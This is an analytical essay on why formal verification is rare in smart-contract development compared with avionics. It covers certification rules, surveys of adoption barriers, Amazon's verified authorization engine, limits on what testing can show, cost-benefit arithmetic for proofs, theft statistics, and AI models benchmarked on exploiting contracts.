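The biggest difference between the two fields is that an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy an authority. Rushby explains that the authority certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. For each new type, it consults the manufacturer and then establishes the "certification basis", which determines the rules that apply.

A manufacturer that wants to replace tests with proofs therefore has to make its case for each project. Its tools must also be qualified for each project and for specific certification objectives, according to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*. A tool that has passed once is much more likely to pass again, so early users bear most of this burden. Formal tools had rarely been qualified when NASA studied whether it was feasible at all, according to its *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools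 under DO-330*. *You keep using that word* (2015) reports that most avionics developers were unfamiliar with formal methods, and most makers of formal tools were unfamiliar with certification.

But the authority also creates demand for proofs. Airbus has to produce evidence about its software whatever method it uses, and verification already took about 70 percent of its development costs, so it saves money when a proof replaces a unit test. The software may stay in service for decades, which gives the company time to recover its investment in tools and training.

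Smart contract developers have no comparable obligation, so a proof usually adds to their costs instead of replacing a mandatory expense. They also release new versions quickly, so a proof may soon be out of date.

### How many projects use proofs

Nobody seems to publish the share of avionics projects that claim credit for proofs under DO-333. The closest thing to a count is Moy's statement in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017) that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, five years after its adoption. Moy blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. He manages SPARK, a version of Ada with a deductive verifier, and the article presents SPARK's procedure as a solution.

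That count is a poor measure of how much the industry uses proof, because companies don't have to announce their use of it and some use predates DO-333. Lockheed Martin chose SPARK for the control software of the C-130J military transport in 1997, and BAE Systems later used it to prove critical properties of that software. The count is also nearly ten years old, and Airbus reported unit proofs for three products in 2019, so the true number of projects is unlikely to be zero today.

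For blockchains, the most direct measure would be the share of deployed or audited contracts that have any formal proof, but that figure may not exist. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners about their tools. They contacted leading auditors, as well as developers at the 200 largest projects in decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers financial services through smart contracts. They received answers from 27 developers (a 10 percent response rate) and 22 auditors (16 percent).

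In the survey, 59 percent of the developers and 48 percent of the auditors used at least one tool for formal verification or property-based fuzzing. The survey doesn't separate the two. Property-based fuzzing, which checks a rule on many generated inputs, takes much less work than a proof, so the share who prove anything could be far smaller. The respondents also worked at leading projects and chose to answer a survey about security tools, so they may use such tools more than most. Even so, 76 percent of the auditors spent no more than a fifth of their time on tools of any kind.

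Chaliasos and colleagues also examined 127 attacks that caused losses of $2.3 billion. When they ran five fully automatic tools on the contracts, the tools detected the flaw behind only 11 of the attacks. All 11 involved reentrancy, in which an outside contract calls back before the first call has finished. Another 47 attacks, with losses of $1.1 billion, exploited missing checks or errors in the contract's logic, which formal verification or property-based fuzzing might have caught. But nobody ran such tools on these contracts, and the estimate assumes that someone would have written the right property, which did not happen at Balancer.

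The security firm Least Authority, describing its own work in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), reports that AI tools are making formal methods more common in audits. But it considers a complete proof about deployed code rarely feasible in an audit of a few weeks. Its clients' code is often at an early stage and changes frequently, some projects lack a full specification, and most of the compilers involved are unverified.

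Least Authority therefore uses solvers and Lean mainly to find possible violations, which its auditors then trace back to the original code to check whether they are real. The auditors also use the formal model to identify what it leaves out, such as network code, and focus their manual review there. The firm doesn't give the number of audits. Its account suggests that the use of formal tools could grow without many more contracts coming with a proof.

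Some researchers would disagree that formal verification is rare. Ter Beek and colleagues argue that its industrial use is wide and growing, well beyond safety-critical systems. They cite ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML uses model checking on descriptions of how its machines should behave, then generates code from those descriptions. But ter Beek and colleagues chose which examples to include, so their survey shows how many fields use formal methods, not what share of projects do. Their definition also includes model checking of designs, which is much more common than proofs about finished code. They themselves write that most software projects lack the discipline of other branches of engineering.

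The only market share among the six cases is CLEARSY's estimate that about 30 percent of radio-based metro systems use B.

### What users and experts see as the obstacles

Three larger studies asked people with some knowledge of formal methods what makes the methods hard to use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, collected 216 responses to an online questionnaire between August 2017 and March 2019. They advertised it in professional groups and on mailing lists, and estimate a response rate of about 1 percent. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in industry.

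For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 prominent specialists, and 130 took part. Each could select up to 12 of 17 listed factors that limit the industrial use of formal methods, or add others.

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people for about an hour each for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most interviewees worked in academia or the public sector, and 17 had helped develop tools they used, but 27 of the 30 interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners.

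| Obstacle | Online survey, 2017–2019 | Experts who selected it, 2020 | Interviewees who raised it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or training | Second toughest | 71.5% | 19 of 29 |
| Limited or immature tools | Moderate | 66.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Large systems or slow provers | Toughest | Not on the list | 16 of 29 |
| Maintaining proofs as code changes | Least difficult | 8.5% (development practices change too fast) | 12 of 29 |
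| Unclear requirements | Not listed separately | Not on the list | 11 of 29 |
| Cost compared with benefit | Not listed; 4 people added it | 26.9% | 10 of 29 |
| Poor fit with certification | Not listed separately | 46.9% | Not reported |

The columns measure different things. An interviewee who never mentioned cost may still consider it a serious problem, whereas an expert had to decide whether to select it. The columns also have gaps. Nobody could rank missing specifications as the main obstacle in the expert survey because its list didn't include them, and the online survey likewise left out cost.

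All three studies identify a lack of skills as a barrier. So does the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, an informal survey of 31 people at nine US organisations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the FAA. Its top three barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment, which included staff changes, contracts and schedules. This agreement is useful evidence because the aerospace group included customers and certification officials as well as specialists. People who teach formal methods or build the tools may still be inclined to conclude that engineers need more training, but two thirds of the experts also criticised their own field, agreeing that academic researchers don't put enough effort into usable, robust tools.

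The studies' findings on maintaining proofs differ, probably largely because they covered different methods. The online survey covered all formal methods, including model checking, where engineers can often just rerun the tool after a change. The interviews covered only deductive verification (broadly defined to include proof assistants), where people have to repair annotations and proofs by hand. Experience with seL4 supports the interviewees, since re-verifying a change to less than 5 percent of its code took about a person-year.

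The evidence on scale is mixed as well. Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed seven users of Dezyne, Verum's language for embedded software. Dezyne's tools model-check each component and then generate C or C++ code. Four of the seven said the approach scaled well. When a component was too complex to check, they split it, and one developer could then verify the parts in minutes. They complained more about expressing complicated algorithms in the language than about scale.

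Verum's management chose the candidates, and one of the study's authors works at Verum, so dissatisfied users may be missing. Chiari and colleagues call their comparison with the expert survey purely indicative. But the six cases support the point about splitting programs into parts that a tool can handle. Airbus and the builders of line 14 did this too. It limited Airbus to narrower theorems, and seL4's developers couldn't divide the work as easily because their invariants concern all of memory.

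None of these studies drew a random sample of software developers. They show which difficulties people meet after trying or at least studying formal methods, but reveal much less about the companies that never considered a proof, presumably the large majority. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that people with more experience of a method were more likely to want to use it again. Experience may have made them more willing, or the people who disliked the method may have already stopped using it and not answered the survey.

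### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon has verified the authorization engine of its cloud business, AWS. The engine changes regularly, and no regulator asked for a proof. It decides whether a user may read or change a customer's data. More than 200 services rely on it, and AWS says it handles over 1.2 billion requests per second.

Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* why Amazon replaced its old authorization engine, which had run for about a decade. Its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change would not disrupt existing customers, and in 2019 they decided they needed more assurance than tests and reviews could give. The old engine was written in Java and used features that Java verifiers handled poorly, so the team wrote a new one in Dafny, the language Cassez used for the deposit contract proof.

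Customers write policies that allow or deny certain requests. In simplified notation, the main specification is:

```
evaluate(policies, request):
    if some policy denies the request:   explicit deny
    else if some policy allows it:       allow
    otherwise:                           implicit deny
```

A policy can limit itself to files whose names match a pattern such as photo-*.jpg, where the star stands for any sequence of characters. Leaving out a second kind of wildcard, the team specified matching like this:

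```
match(pattern, text):
    if the pattern is empty:
        yes if the text is empty too, otherwise no
    if the pattern starts with *:
        yes if match(rest of pattern, text)
        yes if the text is not empty and match(pattern, rest of text)
        otherwise no
    otherwise:
        yes if the first characters agree
               and match(rest of pattern, rest of text)
        otherwise no
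```

The pattern `*b` matches the text `ab`. If the star matches nothing, `b` has to match `a`, which fails. If the star matches `a`, the remaining `b` matches.

This definition is easy to check by eye but takes exponential time in the worst case. The engine uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the input's length. The engineers proved that the two give the same answer for every pattern and text. The fast version has 220 lines of Dafny, half of which exist only for the proof.

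The whole engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof, or about 4 lines for each line of code. The ratio for seL4 in 2009 was 23. The engine needs fewer lines largely because Dafny's automatic prover fills in many of the proof steps.

Getting the specification right was harder, because customers depended on what the old engine actually did. The team first compared an early specification with the old engine on generated inputs and found 13 differences. Throughout 2023, they ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and found 7 more, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. A proof that the code met its specification could not have found any of these 20 differences. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. Amazon put it into service in early 2024, and it makes decisions three times as fast.

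The proofs were also hard to maintain. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, sometimes one with no obvious connection to the change, and this delayed deployment by up to 14 days. In response, the engineers hid irrelevant definitions from the prover and spelled out more steps. The proofs for the text-processing module grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of unstable proof obligations fell from 41 to 4.

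Chakarov and colleagues don't give the effort in person-years, but the project took four years. Only about a third of the effort went into the specification, the code and the proofs. Another third went into compilation, including a new compiler that produces readable Java, and the last third went into testing. Readable Java mattered because the old engine's operators were not Dafny experts and wanted to review the new code themselves. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, an Amazon talk about the project, also mentions that many developers working on the surrounding code didn't know formal methods.

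Amazon's engine resembles the earlier successes. The generated program has only 3,303 lines of Java, its purpose is stable, and the old engine provided a reference for its behaviour. Amazon also had rare expertise, since the paper's 38 authors include Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. Few companies have such a small and heavily used program, or the staff to verify it. But the case shows that a company will pay for a proof even when no regulator requires it, if it expects to gain directly. Amazon wanted to be able to change a critical program quickly without breaking it.

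### How the explanations fit the cases

Cost is only part of the reason formal verification is still rare. Verifying the deposit contract took 7 person-weeks, which many projects that hold millions of dollars could afford. But most projects have far more code. At the same rate of about a third of a working day per line, a project with 5,000 lines would need about seven and a half person-years, and seL4's developers found that effort can grow faster than the code. Developers understandably pay for a check of selected rules instead. AI is already reducing the labour of writing proofs, as the 123 libraries show, so cost may soon become a smaller part of the reason.

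A lack of skills matters less when the theorems are easier to prove. Airbus's developers could prove nearly all their C functions after a twelve-day course, whereas engineers with doctorates in formal methods proved the harder theorem about the deposit contract.

The cost of tools is a larger problem for a single project than for a company that can reuse them. RATP financed Atelier B, Airbus worked with CEA to improve Frama-C, and Amazon built its own compiler. Each expected to use the result for many years. A team with one smart contract to release can't spread the cost, so it depends on the tools that firms such as Certora offer.

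Changing code deserves more weight as an obstacle to formal verification than the experts gave it in 2020. Line 14 and the deposit contract avoided the problem because their code stayed the same. At Amazon and seL4, people update the proofs as part of their normal work. An audit firm that leaves after a few weeks can't maintain proofs this way, and at Euler one new function was enough to expose $197 million.

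Missing specifications matter at least as much, although the surveys barely covered them. The deposit contract and line 14 each started from a clear statement of what the code had to do, which Balancer's pools lacked. It is also unclear who should supply the properties to be verified. When Chaliasos and colleagues asked, 40 percent of respondents named the developers, 20 percent the auditors and 29 percent both, while the rest weren't sure.

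Certification rules affect the use of formal verification mainly indirectly, by forcing companies to pay for strong evidence of some kind. No regulator demanded a proof in any of the six cases. RATP required B in 1995, but as a customer, and six years before the first edition of EN 50128. DO-178C only allows proof as one way to meet some of its objectives. Respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey also rated regulators as a minor motive for using formal methods, well behind their own interest in the subject.

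Incentives seem to explain the difference between the two fields better than any of this. Airbus, RATP and Amazon would suffer badly if their own software failed, and they use that software long enough to benefit from cheaper changes later. Chip design fits this pattern too. Chiari and colleagues point out that the industry adopted formal methods early, and a fault in a finished chip is very expensive to correct.

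An exchange's developers can release their code sooner without a proof, and if the code fails, depositors bear the first losses. Balancer Labs eventually closed because of the theft, but the bug had been in the code for more than four years before the attack, and throughout that period a more thorough proof would have looked like an unnecessary expense.

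## Does more money at stake require a higher level of assurance?

When depositors bear the first losses, developers may verify less than depositors would want. Several people who work on smart contracts argue that a contract holding hundreds of millions of dollars needs stronger evidence of correctness than an ordinary program. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. The more harm a program's failure would do, the more assurance the program needs.
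2. Some contracts hold sums comparable to the cost of an air disaster.
3. A contract's failure is fast and hard to reverse, and attackers are trying to cause it.
4. Testing can't give enough confidence that it won't happen.
5. So these contracts need a proof.

### Who makes the argument

In 2017, Bitcoin Magazine's *Goodbye Bugs?* recommended reserving formal verification for cases where human life or large sums are at stake. In the article, the software engineering professor Andreas Zeller estimated that a full proof costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the article, this might well be worth paying for a contract that holds tens of millions.

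Galois' *Formal Verso*, which advertises the research company's own tool, adds the third premise, that billions of dollars attract attackers who look for corner cases the developers never considered, and the fourth, that a finite number of tests can't cover all those cases. Common Prefix's *Blockchains and Formal Verification* uses an aircraft autopilot to explain formal verification. It advises developers to start considering proof when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on the software that keeps a blockchain's computers in agreement.

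None of the three estimates the cost of an air disaster, but the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million. At that rate, an accident that kills 200 people costs roughly $2.6 billion, not counting the aircraft. The bug that Neodyme found in Solana's shared lending code put about the same amount at risk. The thefts from Balancer and Euler, at roughly $100 million to $200 million each, are each equivalent to 8 to 15 deaths, which is closer to the crash of a small commuter plane. The second premise is therefore true of some contracts, but probably not many.

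### The Trillion Dollar Security project

When the Ethereum Foundation (2025) announced its Trillion Dollar Security project in May 2025, one goal was for companies, institutions or governments to be comfortable keeping more than $1 trillion in a single contract or application.

The project's first report, *Trillion Dollar Security Project*, drew on feedback from hundreds of people and dozens of organisations. It supports the third premise, noting that nobody can intervene once the blockchain has recorded a transaction. It also lists the low adoption of formal verification as a weakness, which it attributes to the methods' complexity and cost, the expertise they require and their poor fit with the way developers work.

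But the Ethereum Foundation planned to start mostly with user experience rather than proofs. Its *Trillion Dollar Security* (2025) explains that the Foundation's research had found the most urgent problems there. One of these is "blind signing", in which a wallet shows a transaction as unreadable data and the user approves it anyway.

Ethereum Foundation's *Trillion Dollar Security Day at Devconnect* (2026) describes a meeting of about eighty security practitioners in Buenos Aires. They said that most recent losses came from failures in operational security, not from new kinds of attack on contracts, and complained that people confuse "audited" with "secure". BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Trillion Dollar Security Pivot* (2026) reports that the Foundation committed $1 million in April 2026 to subsidise audits, with partners including more than 20 audit firms. So the Foundation, which talks about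 the highest stakes, accepts most of the premises of the argument for proof but gives other measures priority.

### What testing can show

The fourth premise has strong support in aviation. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out in 1993 how long it would take to measure very low failure rates. Software doesn't wear out, so it fails only when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is:

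> 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a program must have at most a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years. Even testers running ten thousand copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

A test with no failures would be just as unrealistically long. A program that fails once in a billion hours on average has a probability of e^(−t/10^9) of running for t hours without failing. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is lower than one in a billion hours, testers would have to run the program without failure until this probability falls to 5 percent, which takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

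Removing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. Suppose an observer starts out considering all failure rates equally likely and then sees a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another s hours is:

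> t / (t + s)

When s = t, this is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. Balancer's pools survived four years with their bug, but even if nothing else had changed, that record would have given only even odds of four more.

These limits are less severe for programs that receive few inputs and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set such programs aside because real-time systems rarely behave this way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

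Contracts fit this exception well. Suppose a contract receives 10,000 calls a day and a tester can simulate 10,000 calls a second. Each second of testing then covers a day of use, so testing three billion hours of use would take about four years on one computer, or two weeks on a hundred. Most contracts also don't need a failure rate as low as aviation's. A 0.4 percent probability of failure per year is more than 400 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. If everyone who called a contract behaved randomly, testing would be good enough, and the fourth premise would be false.

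### Why attackers change the calculation

The calculation assumes that test inputs occur with the same probabilities as inputs in real use. Tests that imitated random callers would have shown a very low failure rate for bZx's contract, but the attacker made the harmful self-transfer on purpose. The risk from a deliberate attack depends on whether somebody finds the harmful input, not on how rare that input is.

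How hard people search depends on the money. Suppose a search costs c and finds a usable flaw with probability q, and a successful thief can take V. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, the search pays if:

> q × V > c

If a search for an exploitable bug costs $20,000 and succeeds 1 percent of the time (both numbers are invented), it pays to attack any contract from which a thief could take more than $2 million. A larger prize also justifies a longer search, which is more likely to succeed. Extra deposits therefore increase both the possible loss and the probability of an attack, so the expected loss can grow faster than the deposits. Aviation has no equivalent, because the number of passengers doesn't affect the probability that a sensor fails.

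More money at stake doesn't always require a higher level of assurance, because valuable contracts also attract more audits and more scrutiny from honest reviewers. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that thefts from DeFi projects stayed low in 2025 even as deposits grew, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*.

Thieves also act quickly, which is the third premise. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) analysed 255 thefts of all kinds. In about 76 percent of them, the thieves had moved the money before the theft became public, and only about 7 percent of the money was returned.

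The fourth premise therefore holds because of attackers, not because of the billion-hour calculation. Aviation doesn't require proofs even at level A, so the comparison with aircraft supports stronger evidence for greater harm, but it doesn't show that the evidence should be a proof. Proof is preferable because it covers inputs nobody thought of testing.

### When a proof is worth its cost

Developers can also decide without any comparison to aircraft, by weighing the cost of a proof against the losses it prevents. Verification is worth paying for when:

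> yearly cost < (yearly probability of loss without it − yearly probability with it) × size of the loss

In an invented example, a contract holds $500 million and would lose half of it in a failure. Verification cuts the yearly probability of failure from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, which saves an average of 0.006 × $250 million = $1.5 million a year. If the contract held $5 million and the other assumptions stayed the same, verification would save only $15,000 a year.

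The first amount is several times the top of Zeller's price range. The second would take years to pay for even a cheap proof, and the code may well have changed by then. If a proof and its upkeep cost $200,000 a year, the contract has to hold at least $67 million. But this threshold depends heavily on how much the proof reduces the probability of a loss:

| Fall in the yearly probability of a loss | Average yearly saving for a contract with $500 million | Holdings that justify $200,000 a year |
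|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points | $1.5 million | $67 million |
| 0.3 percentage points | $750,000 | $133 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $250,000 | $400 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | $25,000 | $4 billion |

The case in the last row is plausible. If the specification omits the property an attacker breaks, as happened at Balancer, the proof may reduce the risk very little, however much money the contract holds.

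Nobody seems to have measured the reduction. If researchers followed 1,000 verified and 1,000 unverified contracts for a year, with the probabilities from the example, they would expect 4 losses among the verified contracts and 10 among the unverified ones, a gap that chance alone could produce. Developers who pay for proofs are also likely to be more careful in other ways, which would make the proofs look more effective than they are.

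The rule is also based only on average losses, so people who could lose their savings may reasonably want to pay more than it suggests. At the scale the Ethereum Foundation hopes for, developers could afford almost any proof. If a contract holding $1 trillion could lose half of it, cutting the yearly probability of that loss by one in a million would save $500,000 a year on average. The difficulty would be finding the right properties to prove.

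Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* applies similar reasoning to the whole sector. Julian Sutherland, who leads the company's verification work, estimates that code flaws caused $500 million to $700 million in losses in 2025. He thinks all blockchain projects together almost certainly spent less than $100 million a year on formal verification, and concludes that it is good value. He acknowledges that Nethermind sells formal verification.

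This comparison overstates the benefit of formal verification because it counts every loss from code, including those that more proofs would not have prevented. Formal verification or property-based fuzzing might have caught the attacks behind a little under half of the losses that Chaliasos and colleagues examined. Developers would also have to pay for proofs without knowing which contracts thieves will attack. At $200,000 each, proofs for 2,000 contracts would cost $400 million. It makes more sense to start with the contracts where the most is at stake, and Sutherland himself recommends formal verification for a narrow band of critical code rather than as a general default.

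### Money, lives and the sums really at risk

One objection to this argument is that a passenger's death is irreversible, whereas an insurer can replace stolen money. Many depositors also accept a risk in return for a high yield. Regulators use the $13 million figure to compare measures that slightly reduce the danger to many people, so it doesn't imply that a theft of $13 million is as bad as a death.

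The objection is a good reason not to copy aviation's targets, which would be far too strict for most contracts. It doesn't apply to the break-even rule, which compares money with money. The *Trillion Dollar Security Project* notes that few traditional insurers offer cover for crypto-assets, so victims of a theft may also find it hard to get their money back.

The amount a contract holds can also be a poor guide to the amount it could lose. The Ethereum deposit contract holds well over $100 billion at recent prices, but it cannot pay that money out to anyone. Even when a thief can take everything, selling a huge quantity of one token lowers its price, so the thief gets less than the tokens' quoted value.

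Other contracts put far more at risk than they hold. Some blockchains send cryptographic proofs, like those Miden produces, to Ethereum to show that they processed their transactions correctly. A small contract called a verifier checks these proofs. It may hold no money, but if it accepted a false proof, an attacker could steal from everyone who relies on it. Sutherland considers such contracts especially good candidates for formal verification because they are small and so much depends on them. Developers should therefore grade a contract by what all its users could lose, not by its balance.

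The break-even rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose the developers of the $500 million contract would bear only 5 percent of a loss. Verification would cost them $200,000 and save them an average of $75,000 a year, so they would skip it, even though developers and depositors together would gain $1.3 million. Someone other than the developers would therefore have to demand verification or help pay for it.

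Sutherland expects institutional investors to ask for proofs because they can recheck a proof at any time. But the *Trillion Dollar Security Project* points out that institutions' usual ways of assessing risk assume that someone can change the code and is clearly liable for it, neither of which is true of many contracts.

### Withdrawal limits, pauses and bounties

Other measures may buy more safety for the same money. Suppose the developers of the $500 million contract limit withdrawals to 5 percent of its holdings per day, and can detect a theft and pause the contract within a day. A failure would then cost $25 million instead of $250 million. Even if the probability of failure stays at 1 percent a year, the limit saves $2.25 million a year on average, more than the proof did. Adding the proof would save only another $150,000 a year, less than its assumed cost.

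Pausing contracts sometimes works. In 2025 the lending platform Venus paused its contracts after a theft and recovered the money within hours, according to The Block. At Balancer, pausing worked only for the newest pools.

These measures have drawbacks. A daily limit may drive honest users to a competitor, and whoever can pause a contract can freeze everyone's money or have the key stolen. Bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, have to compete with the amount a thief could take. A legal $5 million bounty may persuade a security researcher not to steal $250 million, but it won't dissuade a state that steals to finance itself.

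A withdrawal limit is also code, and it fails if even one function lets money out without checking the limit. The rule "no more than 5 percent leaves in a day" is well suited to proof because it is short and applies to every function. Enforcing it would also have limited the damage from a bug like Balancer's.

According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Buterin suggested in May 2026 that developers formally verify a secure core and isolate the less critical parts around it. Boeing's engineers took much the same approach with their helicopter.

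### How thieves get the money

The objection with the most data behind it is that thieves mostly don't attack the code. The best figures come from TRM Labs, which traces stolen crypto-assets for law enforcement agencies and exchanges. It sells monitoring services, but it depends less on demand for audits than a security firm does.

TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and the news digest TodayOnChain quotes TRM's breakdown by cause. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) covers the following six months:

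| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | Nearly 150 | 207 |
| Total stolen | $2.87 billion | $972 million |
| Stolen through keys, wallets and other infrastructure | $2.2 billion (76%) | About $740 million (76%) |
| Stolen in other ways, including flaws in contracts | About $670 million | About $230 million |
| Largest thefts | Bybit, $1.46 billion | KelpDAO, $292 million, and Drift, $285 million |

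Fortune (2025) reports that some North Korean thieves gained access in 2025 through jobs inside crypto companies, while others sent messages with links that let them into victims' wallets. A contract treats anyone with the right key as its owner, so a proof that it follows the owner's instructions gives no protection against a thief who has the key.

However, these percentages depend on very few thefts. Attacks on infrastructure account for only about half of the 2025 losses if Bybit is excluded, and about 40 percent of the losses in the first half of 2026 if KelpDAO and Drift are excluded. Flaws in contracts were the most common cause in that later period, with 125 of the 207 thefts. The median theft was about $219,000, while the mean was $4.7 million. For a typical project that isn't a target for North Korea, flawed code is therefore a larger share of the danger than it is of the sector's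 total losses.

In the break-even rule, a proof can lower only the part of the probability that comes from code. Suppose half of the 1 percent yearly risk comes from stolen keys, and verification removes 60 percent of the other half. The total falls by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.6, and the contract with $500 million saves $750,000 a year. The case for verification is weaker, but still good at that size. A contract can also limit what a stolen key can do, for instance by delaying large withdrawals so that the owner can cancel them. Engineers can prove that no function bypasses the delay.

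Estimates of total losses vary widely. For 2025, TRM counted $2.87 billion, Chainalysis $3.4 billion and Global Ledger $4.04 billion. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives two counts for the third quarter of 2026, with similar amounts ($1.28 billion and $1.18 billion) but very different numbers of incidents (268 and 107).

The pattern for all of 2026 may also differ from that of the first half. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports losses of $6.48 billion in October alone, more than six times TRM's total for January to June, so the causes of that month's thefts will dominate the year's figures. In November, wallet breaches were again the main cause, accounting for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million that CertiK counted (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*).

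### AI attackers

AI is changing the probabilities in all these calculations. *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from 117 serious flaws found in earlier audits. In one part, AI agents have to drain money from vulnerable contracts on a private copy of a blockchain. In February 2026, the best model scored 71.0 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for a model released about six months earlier.

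Contracts that hold large sums are probably harder to attack than the contracts in the test. OpenAI notes that many high-value contracts have gone through much more scrutiny. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the dataset and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. But the models in the test are at least ten months old, so attackers can probably do better now.

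Cheaper searches make contracts that hold less money worth attacking. In the earlier example, a search cost $20,000 and paid only if the thief could take more than $2 million. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the threshold falls to $20,000. TRM's figures are consistent with this, since the number of thefts more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while the total stolen fell by more than half. But TRM attributes the increase to the growing number of projects and contracts, and its figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

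Suppose AI raises the yearly probability of a loss from 1 to 3 percent for an unverified contract and from 0.4 to 0.6 percent for a verified one. The average saving from verification would then quadruple, to $6 million a year for a contract holding $500 million and $60,000 for one holding $5 million. If proofs also become cheaper, as the work on the 123 libraries suggests, verification could be worth its cost for contracts holding much less money.

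Developers can use the same models to find flaws before release, which would make unverified contracts safer and reduce the advantage of a proof. So far, the models seem to be better at attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that no model detected more than 45.6 percent of the flaws in EVMbench. OpenAI explains that agents keep trying when their goal is to drain the money, but sometimes stop after finding a single flaw when asked to find them all. That is a problem for developers, who have to find every serious flaw, whereas a thief needs only one.

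Attackers also gain an advantage over time if a contract cannot be changed. Its developers can use only the AI models available before its release, but thieves can try again with each new model. A correct proof still holds against attacks that use later models, so thieves have to look for flaws that the specification doesn't cover.
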